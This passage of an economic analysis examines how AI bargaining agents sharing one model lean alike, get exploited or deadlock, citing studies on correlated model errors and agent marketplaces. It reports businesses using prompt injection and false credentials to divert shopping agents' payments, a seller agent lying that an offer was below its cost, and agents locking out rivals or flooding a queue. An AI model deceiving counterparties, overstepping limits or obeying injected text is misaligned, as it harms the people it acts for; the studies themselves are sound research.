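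However, that 97% is not an estimate of *w*, because the calculation leaves out everything else that made agents on one model differ, including their principals' tastes and luck. It also covers only two instructions, both chosen by Anthropic, and the prompts that 201 people would write for themselves could vary far more. The MIT tournament with the "Art of the Deal" entry is some evidence that they would. It ran 182,812 negotiations between agents written by 286 people, and according to Liang and Xu, it showed that prompt strategy was a central driver of the results. But a contest rewards people for finding unusual prompts, so the tournament probably overstates how much ordinary principals differ.

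According to Clubic, Project Swap's score reflects how highly an agent's final book ranked on a list that Claude had drawn up for the participant. This score does not measure lean either, because Opus agents could have scored better by finding more suitable trading partners, without conceding any less. Clubic also reports that agents with the cooperative instructions were twice as likely to accept a lower-ranked book. Accepting a worse book is much closer to what this reference means by conceding, and on that measure the instructions had a considerable effect.

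Imas and co-authors' experiment has the opposite limitation because it used only one model. It can show that delegates running the same model differ, but not how large those differences are compared with the differences between models.

Delegates can share a lean even when their outcomes vary widely. Suppose human sellers typically get prices within $2 of $50, while delegates running a model that concedes easily get prices within $3 of $45. The delegates' prices vary more, so comparing the spreads would show no added homogenization. But the average seller gets $5 less because of the model that all the sellers share.

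The two experiments therefore measure different things, and both could be right. Principals' prompts may make delegates on the same model differ from one another, while the model sets the average around which they vary. To find out how large each effect is, someone would have to give the same few hundred principals' prompts to several models and re-run every negotiation many times, as Anthropic did with its trading floors.

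Liang and Xu found that the patience written into the prompt had the largest effect on the split. Both sides knew these patience levels, and a rational bargainer would also have responded to them. Much of that variation was therefore a reaction to the situation, which the tester should remove before measuring the lean. Among the factors that a firm can't change with a prompt, the provider best predicted which side got more.

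### Errors that different models share

Nobody seems to have estimated *r* for bargaining. The best large-scale evidence on whether different models make the same mistakes comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the one run by the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models would agree on most questions just by being right.

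When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Stanford's leaderboard and 42% of the time on Hugging Face's. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. These rates are 40% of the way from chance to complete agreement on Stanford's leaderboard and 34% on Hugging Face's.

Choosing models from different companies would have helped only a little. On Stanford's leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed about two percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy made a larger difference. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, while two average models agreed on 60%. If bargaining follows the same pattern, a market split among several leading models may be less diverse than one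 would expect from the number of providers.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with those of human raters. This task is more like bargaining, because a rating can be too high or too low, just as a concession can. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so any oddity in the human rating appears in both errors and makes them look more alike.

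None of these figures can serve as *r*. A correlation across résumés measures whether two models overrate the same applicants, and it would not change if one of them rated every applicant a point higher. In bargaining, a constant shift like that is a large part of the lean. Two models could misjudge the same cases and still differ in how much they concede overall, much as Liang and Xu's providers differed widely in how they divided the surplus. The 0.4 in the worked example is therefore only an illustration, and its match with the 40% above is a coincidence. Kim and colleagues' results do, however, undermine the assumption that *r* is zero.

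They also simulated how such similarity affects a market. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random, used it to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With random and independent rankings, the figure would have been 0.3%. This comparison exaggerates the harm, since firms that judged applicants accurately would also agree about who was unsuitable. Still, it shows that a market can offer fewer real alternatives than it seems to, even when firms use many models. In bargaining, a buyer could similarly try seller after seller and meet the same refusal, although the sellers' delegates run on different models.

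### How many models the market runs on

The last input is *H*, the chance that two delegates run the same model. Counting vendors is a poor way to estimate it, because vendors can build their products on the same model. Liang and Xu list Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit as firms that manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers, but the three firms may use fewer than three models.

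Models with different names can still behave almost identically. On Stanford's leaderboard, a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A firm that can't find out which models its counterparties' delegates run on could check whether the delegates respond to identical offers with nearly identical concessions.

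No independent body appears to publish figures on which models bargaining agents use. The closest available figures come from Ramp, a business credit card company with a commercial interest in the subject, whose index uses billing data from 70,000 firms. Willison (2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.8 accounts for 28.0%, Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%, Fable 5 for 8.0%, and seven other versions for smaller shares.

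The ten shares add up to 63%, and it isn't clear what total they are shares of. They still allow a rough estimate of how often two dollars drawn at random went to the same version. The figure is about 10% if the missing 37% is spread over a great many models, and 24% if it all went to one other model. If the percentages refer to spending on all companies' models, both dollars went to Anthropic at least 40% of the time.

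The better estimate of *H*, 10% or 40%, depends on how alike the versions are. Liang and Xu's self-play tests suggest that this varies by provider. OpenAI's three models divided the surplus almost identically, so treating them as one model would lose little. Alibaba's three models differed more from one another than any two providers' averages did. A tester can treat a family as one model or count each version separately, as long as *w* and *r* come from tests that group the models in the same way.

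Spending is also an imperfect guide to the number of delegates, because a dollar buys more negotiations on a cheap model and most of this money presumably went on tasks other than bargaining. But more accurate market shares would not narrow the estimate much. With *w* at 0.75 and *H* anywhere between 0.10 and 0.24, the sharing coefficient lies between 0.07 and 0.18 if different models are unrelated, and between 0.34 and 0.41 if their leans correlate at 0.4. A firm with a limited measurement budget should therefore spend it on testing whether different models lean the same way.

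## When the shared lean is soft

A soft delegate does its principal no harm until a counterparty presses it for concessions. If thousands of delegates run on the same soft model, one unusually aggressive counterparty can press all of them.

The outlier first looks for a tactic, which here means any way of bargaining or presenting an offer that wins a concession the situation doesn't require. Anyone who can rent the model can practise on it in private instead of on real opponents, and the principals who depend on it won't know.

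A tactic that works on one copy will probably work on others, because copies with similar prompts and reservation prices tend to concede at the same point. Human sellers differ in temper and experience, so a tactic that works on one may fail on another.

With AI delegates, the outlier can then use the tactic in thousands of negotiations at once, rather than one at a time like a human haggler. Pactum's system negotiated with Walmart's suppliers on that scale.

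Each loss may also be too small for the person who bears it to notice. A seller who gets $45 for the lamp sees a completed sale at $5 above her limit. To learn about the missing $5, she would have to find out what the buyer would have paid or compare her price with those of many other sellers, and few people would do either for $5.

### What a tactic costs to find

Finding a tactic costs about the same whether it works on ten delegates or on 10,000. Suppose the search costs $20,000 in staff time and practice negotiations, and the tactic gains $5 a deal. Against 10,000 identical delegates it earns $50,000, a profit of $30,000. In a varied population of the same size, where it works on a tenth of the delegates, it earns $5,000 and the outlier loses $15,000. The varied delegates may be just as soft, but in this example no single weakness is common enough to pay for the search.

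If *N* is the number of deals, *q* the share of delegates on which the tactic works, *g* the gain per deal and *C* the cost of the search, the outlier's profit is

*N* × *q* × *g* − *C*

The outlier in the example breaks even when *q* is 40%, so the largest model's market share is especially important. In the earlier market where three models had shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, a tactic that works on every copy of the largest model earns $25,000 and is still profitable. If different prompts make a quarter of those copies immune, the tactic earns $18,750, which is not enough to break even.

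Variety among delegates protects them less as markets grow and searching for tactics gets cheaper. With 100,000 deals, a tactic that works on a tenth of the delegates earns $50,000 again. If AI agents can do the searching for $2,000, such a tactic is worth finding even with 10,000 deals.

The $20,000 spent on the search is a loss to the market, because the work produces nothing except a transfer of $50,000 from the sellers to the outlier. If several outliers search independently, each of them spends another $20,000.

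### How far one tactic carries

Whether a tenth is realistic depends on how differently models respond to the same tactic. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured this for sales talk. The researchers showed a model two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence of sales talk to one. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

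A seller who charges that premium sells as often as one who uses no sales talk and charges no premium. The premium is therefore extra profit, and the buyer never sees it. The table applies the percentages from tests with headphones to a $50 lamp. Jev is a model that outputs a choice instead of text.

| Model | Best-seller claim | Expert recommendation | Favourable wording of the return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
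| **GPT-4o** | $6.45 | $9.90 | $11.15 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | $5.20 | $4.20 | $0.80 |
| **Claude Sonnet** | $0.90 | $0.80 | $3.80 |
| **Claude Haiku** | $4.90 | $2.00 | $4.65 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | $6.70 | $7.00 | $0 |
| **Jev** | $1.00 | $0.75 | $0 |

Four of the six models tolerate a premium of about $5 for the best-seller claim. Suppose each model handled a sixth of 10,000 sales, and the seller charged the extra $5 only where the delegate would accept it. The claim would earn about $33,000, enough to pay for a $20,000 search. The favourable wording is worth $5 only on GPT-4o, so it would earn about $8,300, too little to pay for the same search. A varied market therefore discourages sellers from searching for one model's quirks. It does much less against sales talk that most models respond to, which sellers hardly need to search for anyway.

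Other studies also find that some tactics work on many models. In the shopping tests of *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), popularity claims reduced accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5% across all the models. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) estimates that a moderately strong claim of authority moved recommendations as much as a 15.3% price cut would. For the lamp, that would be a $7.65 discount, which falls between the values for Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o in the table.

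Within a single model, the size of the effect varies but the direction seems to hold. GPT-4o's premium for the best-seller claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across six pairs of headphones. Buecheler and colleagues also scored nine claims, picked the best one, and measured it again on data they had not used to choose it, where it was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine. That is encouraging for an outlier, who needs a tactic that keeps working after the search.

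In these tests, the models chose between listed products without haggling. The researchers stipulated that the claims were true, so part of each premium may be a sensible response to information. A model with a small premium may still respond to sales talk. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet clearly favoured the product with the expert recommendation, but it switched away after a small price rise. Amazon's Nova Micro, which the table leaves out, reacted so little to price that it still chose the supposed best-seller at more than twice the price.

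### Losses that people did not notice

The best evidence on unnoticed losses comes from Project Deal, Anthropic's office marketplace. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Their answers went into the agents' prompts. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

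Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. Two mixed Opus 4.5 with the weaker Haiku 4.5, and in the other two every agent used Opus. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that participants later exchanged the goods, but they did not learn which market it was until they had answered a survey. The four markets produced 782 deals.

Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but much of that gap may reflect differences in what the agents bought. Anthropic compared items that sold in at least two of the markets and estimated that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer for the same item, and that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller. These differences are large for a market with a median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

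Aggressive instructions did not significantly raise sellers' prices. Sellers who gave them were about five percentage points more likely to sell an item, and buyers who gave them paid 56 cents more, but chance could easily explain both differences. A principal with a weak model could not make up for it by telling it to bargain hard, at least in this market.

People with the weaker model gave few signs of noticing. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 for fairness and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Opus users were 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku.

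The fairness scores may be weaker evidence than they look. Haiku users tended to pay too much as buyers and get too little as sellers. If one end of the scale meant that a deal favored the buyer and the other that it favored the seller, their ratings would cancel in the average even if people noticed both problems. The preference result is also imprecise, since 17 out of 28 is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to nearly 80%. On the other hand, participants saw their results from all four markets before they answered. A real principal would see only one result, which should make a bad deal harder to spot.

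Project Deal tested a gap in capability rather than a soft lean. Haiku may have misjudged what items were worth, or Opus may have found better trading partners. When selling the same lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and got $65 after several buyers showed interest, while Haiku asked for $40 and settled for $35. The asking prices already differed by $20, two thirds of the final $30 gap. The experiment also had no outlier looking for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. It supports the claim that people can overlook losses of a few dollars, but it provides little evidence of how often a shared lean would cause them.

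### Manipulation and first offers

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) included businesses that tried to manipulate their customers' agents. In its simulated markets, customers' assistants ordered from restaurants or hired contractors, and the businesses' agents answered questions and sent offers. Some businesses added manipulative text to their descriptions, including false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the model. The researchers compared the results with those of honest descriptions.

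A separate test measured how often each assistant bought from whichever business made the first of three offers. The table combines both sets of results. Most of the first-offer figures come from Microsoft's post on *Magentic Marketplace*.

| Customer's model | Response to manipulation | Bought from the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | Resisted every tactic | 93.3% |
| **GPT-4.1** | Largely resisted | 60% (contractors) |
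| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | Resisted all but strong prompt injection | 86.7% |
| **GPT-4o** | Prompt injection diverted every payment | 100% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | Prompt injection diverted every payment; false credentials and popularity also worked | 80% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | Same as GPT-OSS-20B | 100% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | Made too few purchases to judge | No purchases |

The paper names Sonnet 4.5 as the fully resistant model, while the text of the post names Sonnet 4.

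A single prompt injection captured every payment from copies of GPT-4o, but the same kind of text had no effect on Sonnet 4.5. In a market divided evenly between the two models, prompt injection would capture half of the payments instead of all of them. Mixing models would not reduce the preference for first offers, because every model that made purchases favoured them. A business that knows this can charge more than its competitors if it replies first.

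*Magentic Marketplace* reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 with contractors. Most of the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 purchases. The three businesses were identical in a companion test of whether listing order mattered. If they were also identical in the first-offer test, customers lost nothing by taking the first offer, and the test would show that the assistants did not wait to compare offers, but not how much they would overpay.

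Later studies tested whether agents favour the option they see first when all the options are already available. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a benchmark in which shopping agents running on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose from the top half of the products 77% of the time. In Buecheler and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o picked the first product 56.3% of the time, only slightly more than chance.

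*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels. Five small models chose the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, regardless of what it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, passed a test for responding to more than position. Newer and larger models therefore seem able to compare the options they are shown. None of these studies tests whether an agent will wait for an offer that has not arrived, so it is unclear whether current models still rush to accept the first offer.

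### What limits the damage

A reservation price caps each seller's loss. If the delegate respects a seller's $40 minimum, she can lose at most $10 compared with an even split. But the cap applies to each deal separately, so 10,000 sellers could lose $100,000 in total. A naive delegate may also accept less than the minimum. A hard limit enforced outside the model can prevent that, but it can't prevent a bad price that still meets the minimum.

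Many limits also allow a wide range of prices. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked hotels that averaged $247 a night, while Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini averaged $393. A traveller with a generous budget could pay either amount without reaching the limit, though some of the extra $146 bought better hotels.

A price limit also fails to protect a buyer who cannot judge what they are getting, since a car repair can be within budget and still be unnecessary. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic often does. When the agents traded repeatedly, the sellers' agents got away with widespread fraud because the buyers' agents looked mostly at price.

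Competition may reduce the outlier's gain. If one seller charges soft delegates $5 too much, a rival can win the sale by charging $4 too much, and sellers can keep undercutting each other until the gain is gone. This should work when delegates see the offers side by side. In Buecheler and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B almost never chose the more expensive of two identical products when the difference was 10%. Competition works much less well if delegates accept the first offer they get, because the rival's lower offer comes too late.

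In *Magentic Marketplace*, adding competitors did not solve this problem. When customers' assistants in the restaurant market received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

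Rivals may also copy a tactic instead of undercutting the outlier who uses it. *Toolflation* (2026) studies simulated markets for software tools in which ten sellers compete through agents running on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It describes the agents as spontaneously optimising their descriptions to appeal to buyers' agents. If every seller makes the same boast, none of them gains an advantage from it. But a bargaining tactic can still work after it spreads. Once every buyer knows how to get the lamp for $45, every soft seller gets $45, unless several buyers want the same lamp and bid against each other.

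A shared model has an advantage in defence, since its provider can repair a weakness once and protect every user. In a varied market, each provider has to find and fix its own model's weaknesses. But someone has to notice the weakness first, and softness is hard to notice because self-play hides it and deals that close look like successes. The loss can therefore last much longer than a visible failure would. An outlier who gains $5 each time they use a tactic, and uses it 500 times a day, recovers the $20,000 cost of finding it in eight days.

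Fixing one weakness can also leave others in place. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulation tactic in Microsoft's tests but still took the first offer 93.3% of the time. Jev barely responded to the best-seller claim in the table, but a stronger version of it was worth a 15.4% premium. A repair protects only the principals who switch to the repaired version, and an update that creates a new weakness spreads as widely as one that fixes an old weakness. The outlier can start testing each new version on the day the provider releases it.

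## When the shared lean is tough

When two tough copies bargain over the lamp, each demands $15 of a $20 surplus and neither gets anything. Economists have long asked why bargainers fail to agree when both would gain from a deal. Their answers help predict when copies of one model will reach an impasse and when they will resolve it.

### Demands that clash

The mathematician John Nash reduced the problem to a single move in 1953. In the Nash demand game, the buyer and the seller each name the gain they want without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands add up to no more than the surplus, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

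A pair of demands is an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own demand. Every pair that adds up to exactly $20 is an equilibrium, including $10 and $10, $15 and $5, and $19 and $1. Two demands of $15 are not, because either side could earn $5 by asking for $5 instead. Tough delegates clash because each aims for an equilibrium that favours its own principal.

This doesn't explain why neither side backs down once the clash is plain. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain from being unable to retreat. If the seller has promised a business partner at least $55, and the buyer knows it, the buyer may as well pay $55. Crawford (1982) worked out what happens when both sides try this at once. In his model, each side announces a demand. If the demands clash, each side decides whether to back down, and only that side knows how much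 it would lose by doing so.

Suppose retreating would cost the seller $2 in lost face. Accepting $45 would still leave her $3 ahead, so she retreats if she expects the buyer to stand firm. If retreating would cost her $7, she would rather lose the sale. When both sides have costs above $5, the lamp goes unsold, even though each demand may have been a reasonable gamble at the start.

Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that Crawford showed every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement if a large penalty for retreating is unlikely. When the penalty is usually small, each side risks little by making a tough demand, so both make one, and occasionally neither backs down because the penalty turns out to be large for both.

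A delegate can make such commitments very easily. A seller's principal can make retreat impossible with one line of text telling the delegate never to sell below $55, and the buyer's principal can do the equivalent before the two delegates meet. Copies of a tough model may stand firm without any such instruction, so both sides are more likely to stand firm in the same negotiation.

### Waiting for the other side to give way

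Real bargainers can usually keep talking after their demands clash. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study what happens when each side suspects the other may be obstinate, meaning it will never change its demand. A flexible bargainer then has a reason to act obstinate too, since the other side may give in. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares the result to a war of attrition, in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to quit loses.

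Suppose both of the lamp's delegates have demanded $15, and each round of delay reduces the value of any deal by 2%. A delegate that gives way now gets $5. If it waits and the other gives way, it gets $15, which is $10 more. Waiting one round costs it 2% of $5, or 10 cents, so waiting is worthwhile if the other side has at least a 1% chance of giving way in that round. In equilibrium, each side gives way at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent:

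chance of giving way per round = cost of delay × (gain from giving way) / (extra gain from winning) = 2% × $5 / $10 = 1%

With each round of silence, each side grows more confident that the other is obstinate. If one delegate in 100 is obstinate, each side becomes certain after about 460 rounds, by which time every flexible delegate has given way.

A flexible delegate is indifferent between waiting and giving way at once, so it can expect only the $5 it would get by doing the latter. The two delegates together expect $10 from a $20 surplus, and delay consumes most of the other $10. Lowering the cost of each round doesn't help in this model. At a cost of 0.2% per round, each side gives way a tenth as often, so they wait ten times as long and lose the same amount.

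Abreu and Gul found that delay and waste disappear as obstinate bargainers become rare. In their full model, a bargainer can choose among many demands, and the more patient side gets the larger share, so two equally patient sides end up near an even split. The lamp's delegates can't reach an even split, because $15 is the only demand open to them. They are also exactly matched, so neither has more reason than the other to concede first. They lose half of the surplus however rare obstinacy is. Whether an even split is available therefore matters a good deal, and the experiments with language models described below suggest the same.

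People in laboratory experiments behave much as this theory predicts. When Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer added obstinate players to the game in *Bargaining and reputation*, the other subjects mimicked them. If flexible delegates also mimic obstinate ones, a tough model could slow bargaining even among principals who don't use it.

### Impasses that no delegate could prevent

Some deals fail even when nobody is too tough. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own reservation price and aren't sure that a worthwhile deal exists. They proved that no way of bargaining can close every worthwhile deal in this situation unless an outsider subsidises it or someone has to accept a loss. A seller with a limit of $40 gains by acting as if it were $48, and a buyer with a limit of $60 gains by acting as if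 it were $52. When the surplus is small, these exaggerations leave no price that both sides will accept.

Private limits are harmless if everyone knows that a certain price suits both sides. If every seller would accept $50 and every buyer would pay it, they can trade at $50 without revealing their limits.

The size of the unavoidable loss depends on how uncertain the two sides are. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from $20 to $100, independently of the other's. Under the best possible arrangement, a sale happens only when the surplus is at least a quarter of that range, or $20. The lamp, with a surplus of exactly $20, just qualifies. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but these have the smallest surpluses and account for only about 16% of the total.

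Only losses beyond this level count against the delegates. If delegates on a shared model lose 40% of the surplus in such a market, better bargaining could have prevented at most 24 percentage points of that loss. A tester should also look at the surplus in each failed deal, because missing a $50 surplus is much stronger evidence of a tough lean than missing a $5 one.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that is partly excusable. A seller's delegate running Claude Sonnet 5 could accept no less than $22.40, and a buyer's delegate running GPT-5.1 could pay no more than $26.60. Neither knew the other's limit. When the buyer offered $25, the seller noted in its private reasoning that this would give it a profit of $2.60, but it told the buyer that $25 was below its cost. The buyer took this claim as evidence that the cost was probably somewhat above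 $25. It made a last offer of $26, which the seller refused.

The surplus was only $4.20, so exaggeration could easily have prevented a deal even between sound bargainers. But the seller's last refusal was not sound bargaining. The seller had the final message and could not make another offer, so it was choosing between $3.60 and nothing.

### Copies match easily but struggle to differ

To reach a deal in a single move, both copies must pick the obvious split if there is one, such as $50 for the lamp. If there isn't, one must insist and the other must give way.

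Suppose the buyer and seller have agreed on the lamp's price but not on the delivery date. The seller's van can deliver only on Friday, which would give the buyer $15 of the surplus and the seller $5, or next month, which would reverse those shares. If two copies reason identically, either each will insist on the date that favors its side or each will defer to the other, and in both cases they won't agree on a date.

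Ballestero and colleagues tested both abilities with the naming games mentioned earlier. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name one example from each of 12 categories, such as cities, colours and diseases. Some players only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and some were rewarded for giving a different one. The researchers asked each model each question 50 times under each rule, for a total of 28,800 answers, and calculated how often two players would have matched.

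| | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies were more than twice as good as people at matching but far worse at differing. Rewarding them for differing cut their matches from 58% to 27%, which wasn't enough to offset their high starting rate. Pairs of different models failed to differ only a third as often as copies.

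Models varied widely around the average for copies. When the task rewarded different answers, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B still gave the same answer 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so only 11% of the time. Reasoning models were better than other models at giving different answers and about equally good at giving matching ones.

The copies had difficulty even though they seem to have understood the game. When they were rewarded for giving different answers, most of the models' written reasoning was about choosing something obscure, which is sensible. But copies that search for an obscure city in the same way can choose the same one. The models also had plenty of answers to choose from. When the researchers asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time.

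Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. It lowered the rate of matching by two percentage points when differing was rewarded and raised it by 1.7 points when matching was rewarded, and chance could explain both changes. However, models without a reasoning mode became significantly better at differing.

Giving the models varied identities didn't solve the problem either. The researchers told each model that it was playing for a person of a certain age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education, using details from the human participants. This made the models' answers more like people's, but when different answers earned more, copies still matched much more often than people did. Principals' personal details may therefore not be enough to make their delegates behave differently.

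### From naming games to bargaining

The ability to match should carry over to bargaining when both sides can see the same obvious split. Consistent with this, Liang and Xu's models drifted towards equal shares even when one side was in a stronger position. But $50 is only obvious to delegates that know both limits. If each knows only its own, it can't work out the midpoint, and the copies have to match on something else, such as a list price or a round number.

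Copies of the same model could have more trouble making different choices in bargaining than in the naming games. Two players who pick letters of the alphabet at random match only 4% of the time, because there are 26 letters. In a dispute over a delivery date, a delegate can only insist or give way, so two delegates that choose at random make the same choice half the time. Players in the naming games also didn't care which of them gave which answer, whereas a bargainer gets a better deal by insisting if the other side gives way, which gives both copies a reason to insist.

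In other respects, agreement is easier in bargaining than in the naming games, which allowed one answer and no conversation. Buyers and sellers have different roles, exchange messages and usually get several tries. Suppose that two copies fail to agree whenever they make the same choice, and that rounds are independent. If they make the same choice half the time, 97% of pairs will have a deal within five rounds. That falls to 41% if they make the same choice 90% of the time.

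Ballestero and colleagues collected their data in November 2025 from models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers newer models that interact for longer and describes several failures caused by agents acting alike. When 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them each created a branch of the code and gave it the same name. Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does. Although they could talk to one another, they settled on one strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

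Another experiment resembles tough bargaining over a limited resource. Agents had to get jobs through a shared queue and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how common such outcomes were, so these cases show only that they can happen.

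In the closest parallel to a dispute in which someone must give way, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran the test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 either never reached a settlement or ended when one agent locked the others out. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

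Newer models can therefore often end a conflict between copies when they have time and a way to talk. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare how fast each version of the program ran, and those with slower versions gave up their own instructions. But ending a conflict is not always as good as reaching a deal. Some agents stopped work and asked a person to step in, and if the two delegates bargaining over the lamp had done this, the lamp would have gone unsold. Anthropic ran only copies in this test, so it doesn't show whether three different models would have settled more easily.

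### Tougher demands with better information

Myerson and Satterthwaite's result suggests that delegates would close more deals if they knew each other's limits. Erdogan and colleagues tested this by varying how much information the same models had about the other side. They ran ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each against copies of itself, and told every agent to maximise its own gain. The results depended heavily on whether the agents made their demands at the same time or in turn.

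The simultaneous version was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In one condition, each agent knew its own limit and how the buyers' and sellers' limits ranked. In the other, it knew everyone's exact limits. The table gives the share of the possible surplus that the agents realised across 30 such markets.

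| Model | Rankings only | Exact limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.7** | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 97% | 78% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Exact information reduced the surplus for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auction had paired buyers and sellers almost perfectly in both conditions, and those pairs could have realised more than 99% of the surplus. Pairs failed to trade because the seller asked for more than the buyer offered. A seller who knows that the buyer would pay $60 for the lamp may ask for $57, while a buyer who knows that the seller would take $40 may offer $43. With exact information, sellers running every model asked for a larger markup over their costs, and buyers running nine of the ten offered less.

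This is the Nash demand game played by real models. Every agent knew exactly which deals were worthwhile, so private information can't explain the lost surplus. By this measure, all of the 35.9% that Claude Opus 5.5 lost counts as avoidable.

Most of the damage came in the markets where a failed trade lost the most surplus. Erdogan and colleagues sorted the markets by how much surplus the last worthwhile trade offered. When that trade offered a lot, exact information reduced the number of trades for nine models and left it unchanged for Claude Sonnet 5. When it offered little, several models traded more with exact information. A wide gap between the two sides' limits leaves both more room to demand too much.

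Claude Opus 5.5 realised nearly all of the surplus when it knew only the rankings but lost more than a third of it when it knew the limits, so this evidence doesn't support calling it simply tough or soft. A firm that tests a model with the other side's limit hidden, as in the earlier procedure, could therefore miss a failure that appears when delegates learn each other's limits from leaks, records or past deals.

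Mixing models wouldn't reliably prevent this failure. The researchers also ran all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3, with one model buying and the other selling. Exact information reduced the surplus in every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. The surplus fell even in the pairings with Gemini 3.7 Flash, although that model had gained when it traded with its own copies. The pairings didn't include Claude Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.7, two of the models with the largest losses, so it's unclear how they would do against other models.

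When one buyer and one seller instead alternated offers on a single item, exact information usually helped copies agree. With at most six messages, copies of Grok 4.7 reached a deal in 80% of negotiations when they knew only that a worthwhile price existed, and in all of them when they knew both sides' price limits. But the side that made the first offer got most of the surplus. Sellers running Grok 4.7 got 98.7% of it when they started and 17.4% when the buyer did. For the lamp, those shares would mean prices of $59.74 and $43.48.

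The order of play gives two copies a reason to behave differently, which they lack in the naming games. The one that goes first insists and the other gives way, so toughness leads to exploitation instead of impasse. If chance decides who starts, each principal breaks even over many deals, but a firm that always makes the first offer would win every time.

More time made the division fairer for many models but not all. With exact information and only two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% when they started and 0.4% when they responded. With six messages, they got 74.5% and 32.6%. GPT-5.1 could also become tougher near the deadline. With exact information, it made an offer at the last opportunity in 17 of 30 negotiations and raised its demand in 13 of those. When it knew only that a worthwhile price existed, it made 5 such offers and raised its demand in 2.

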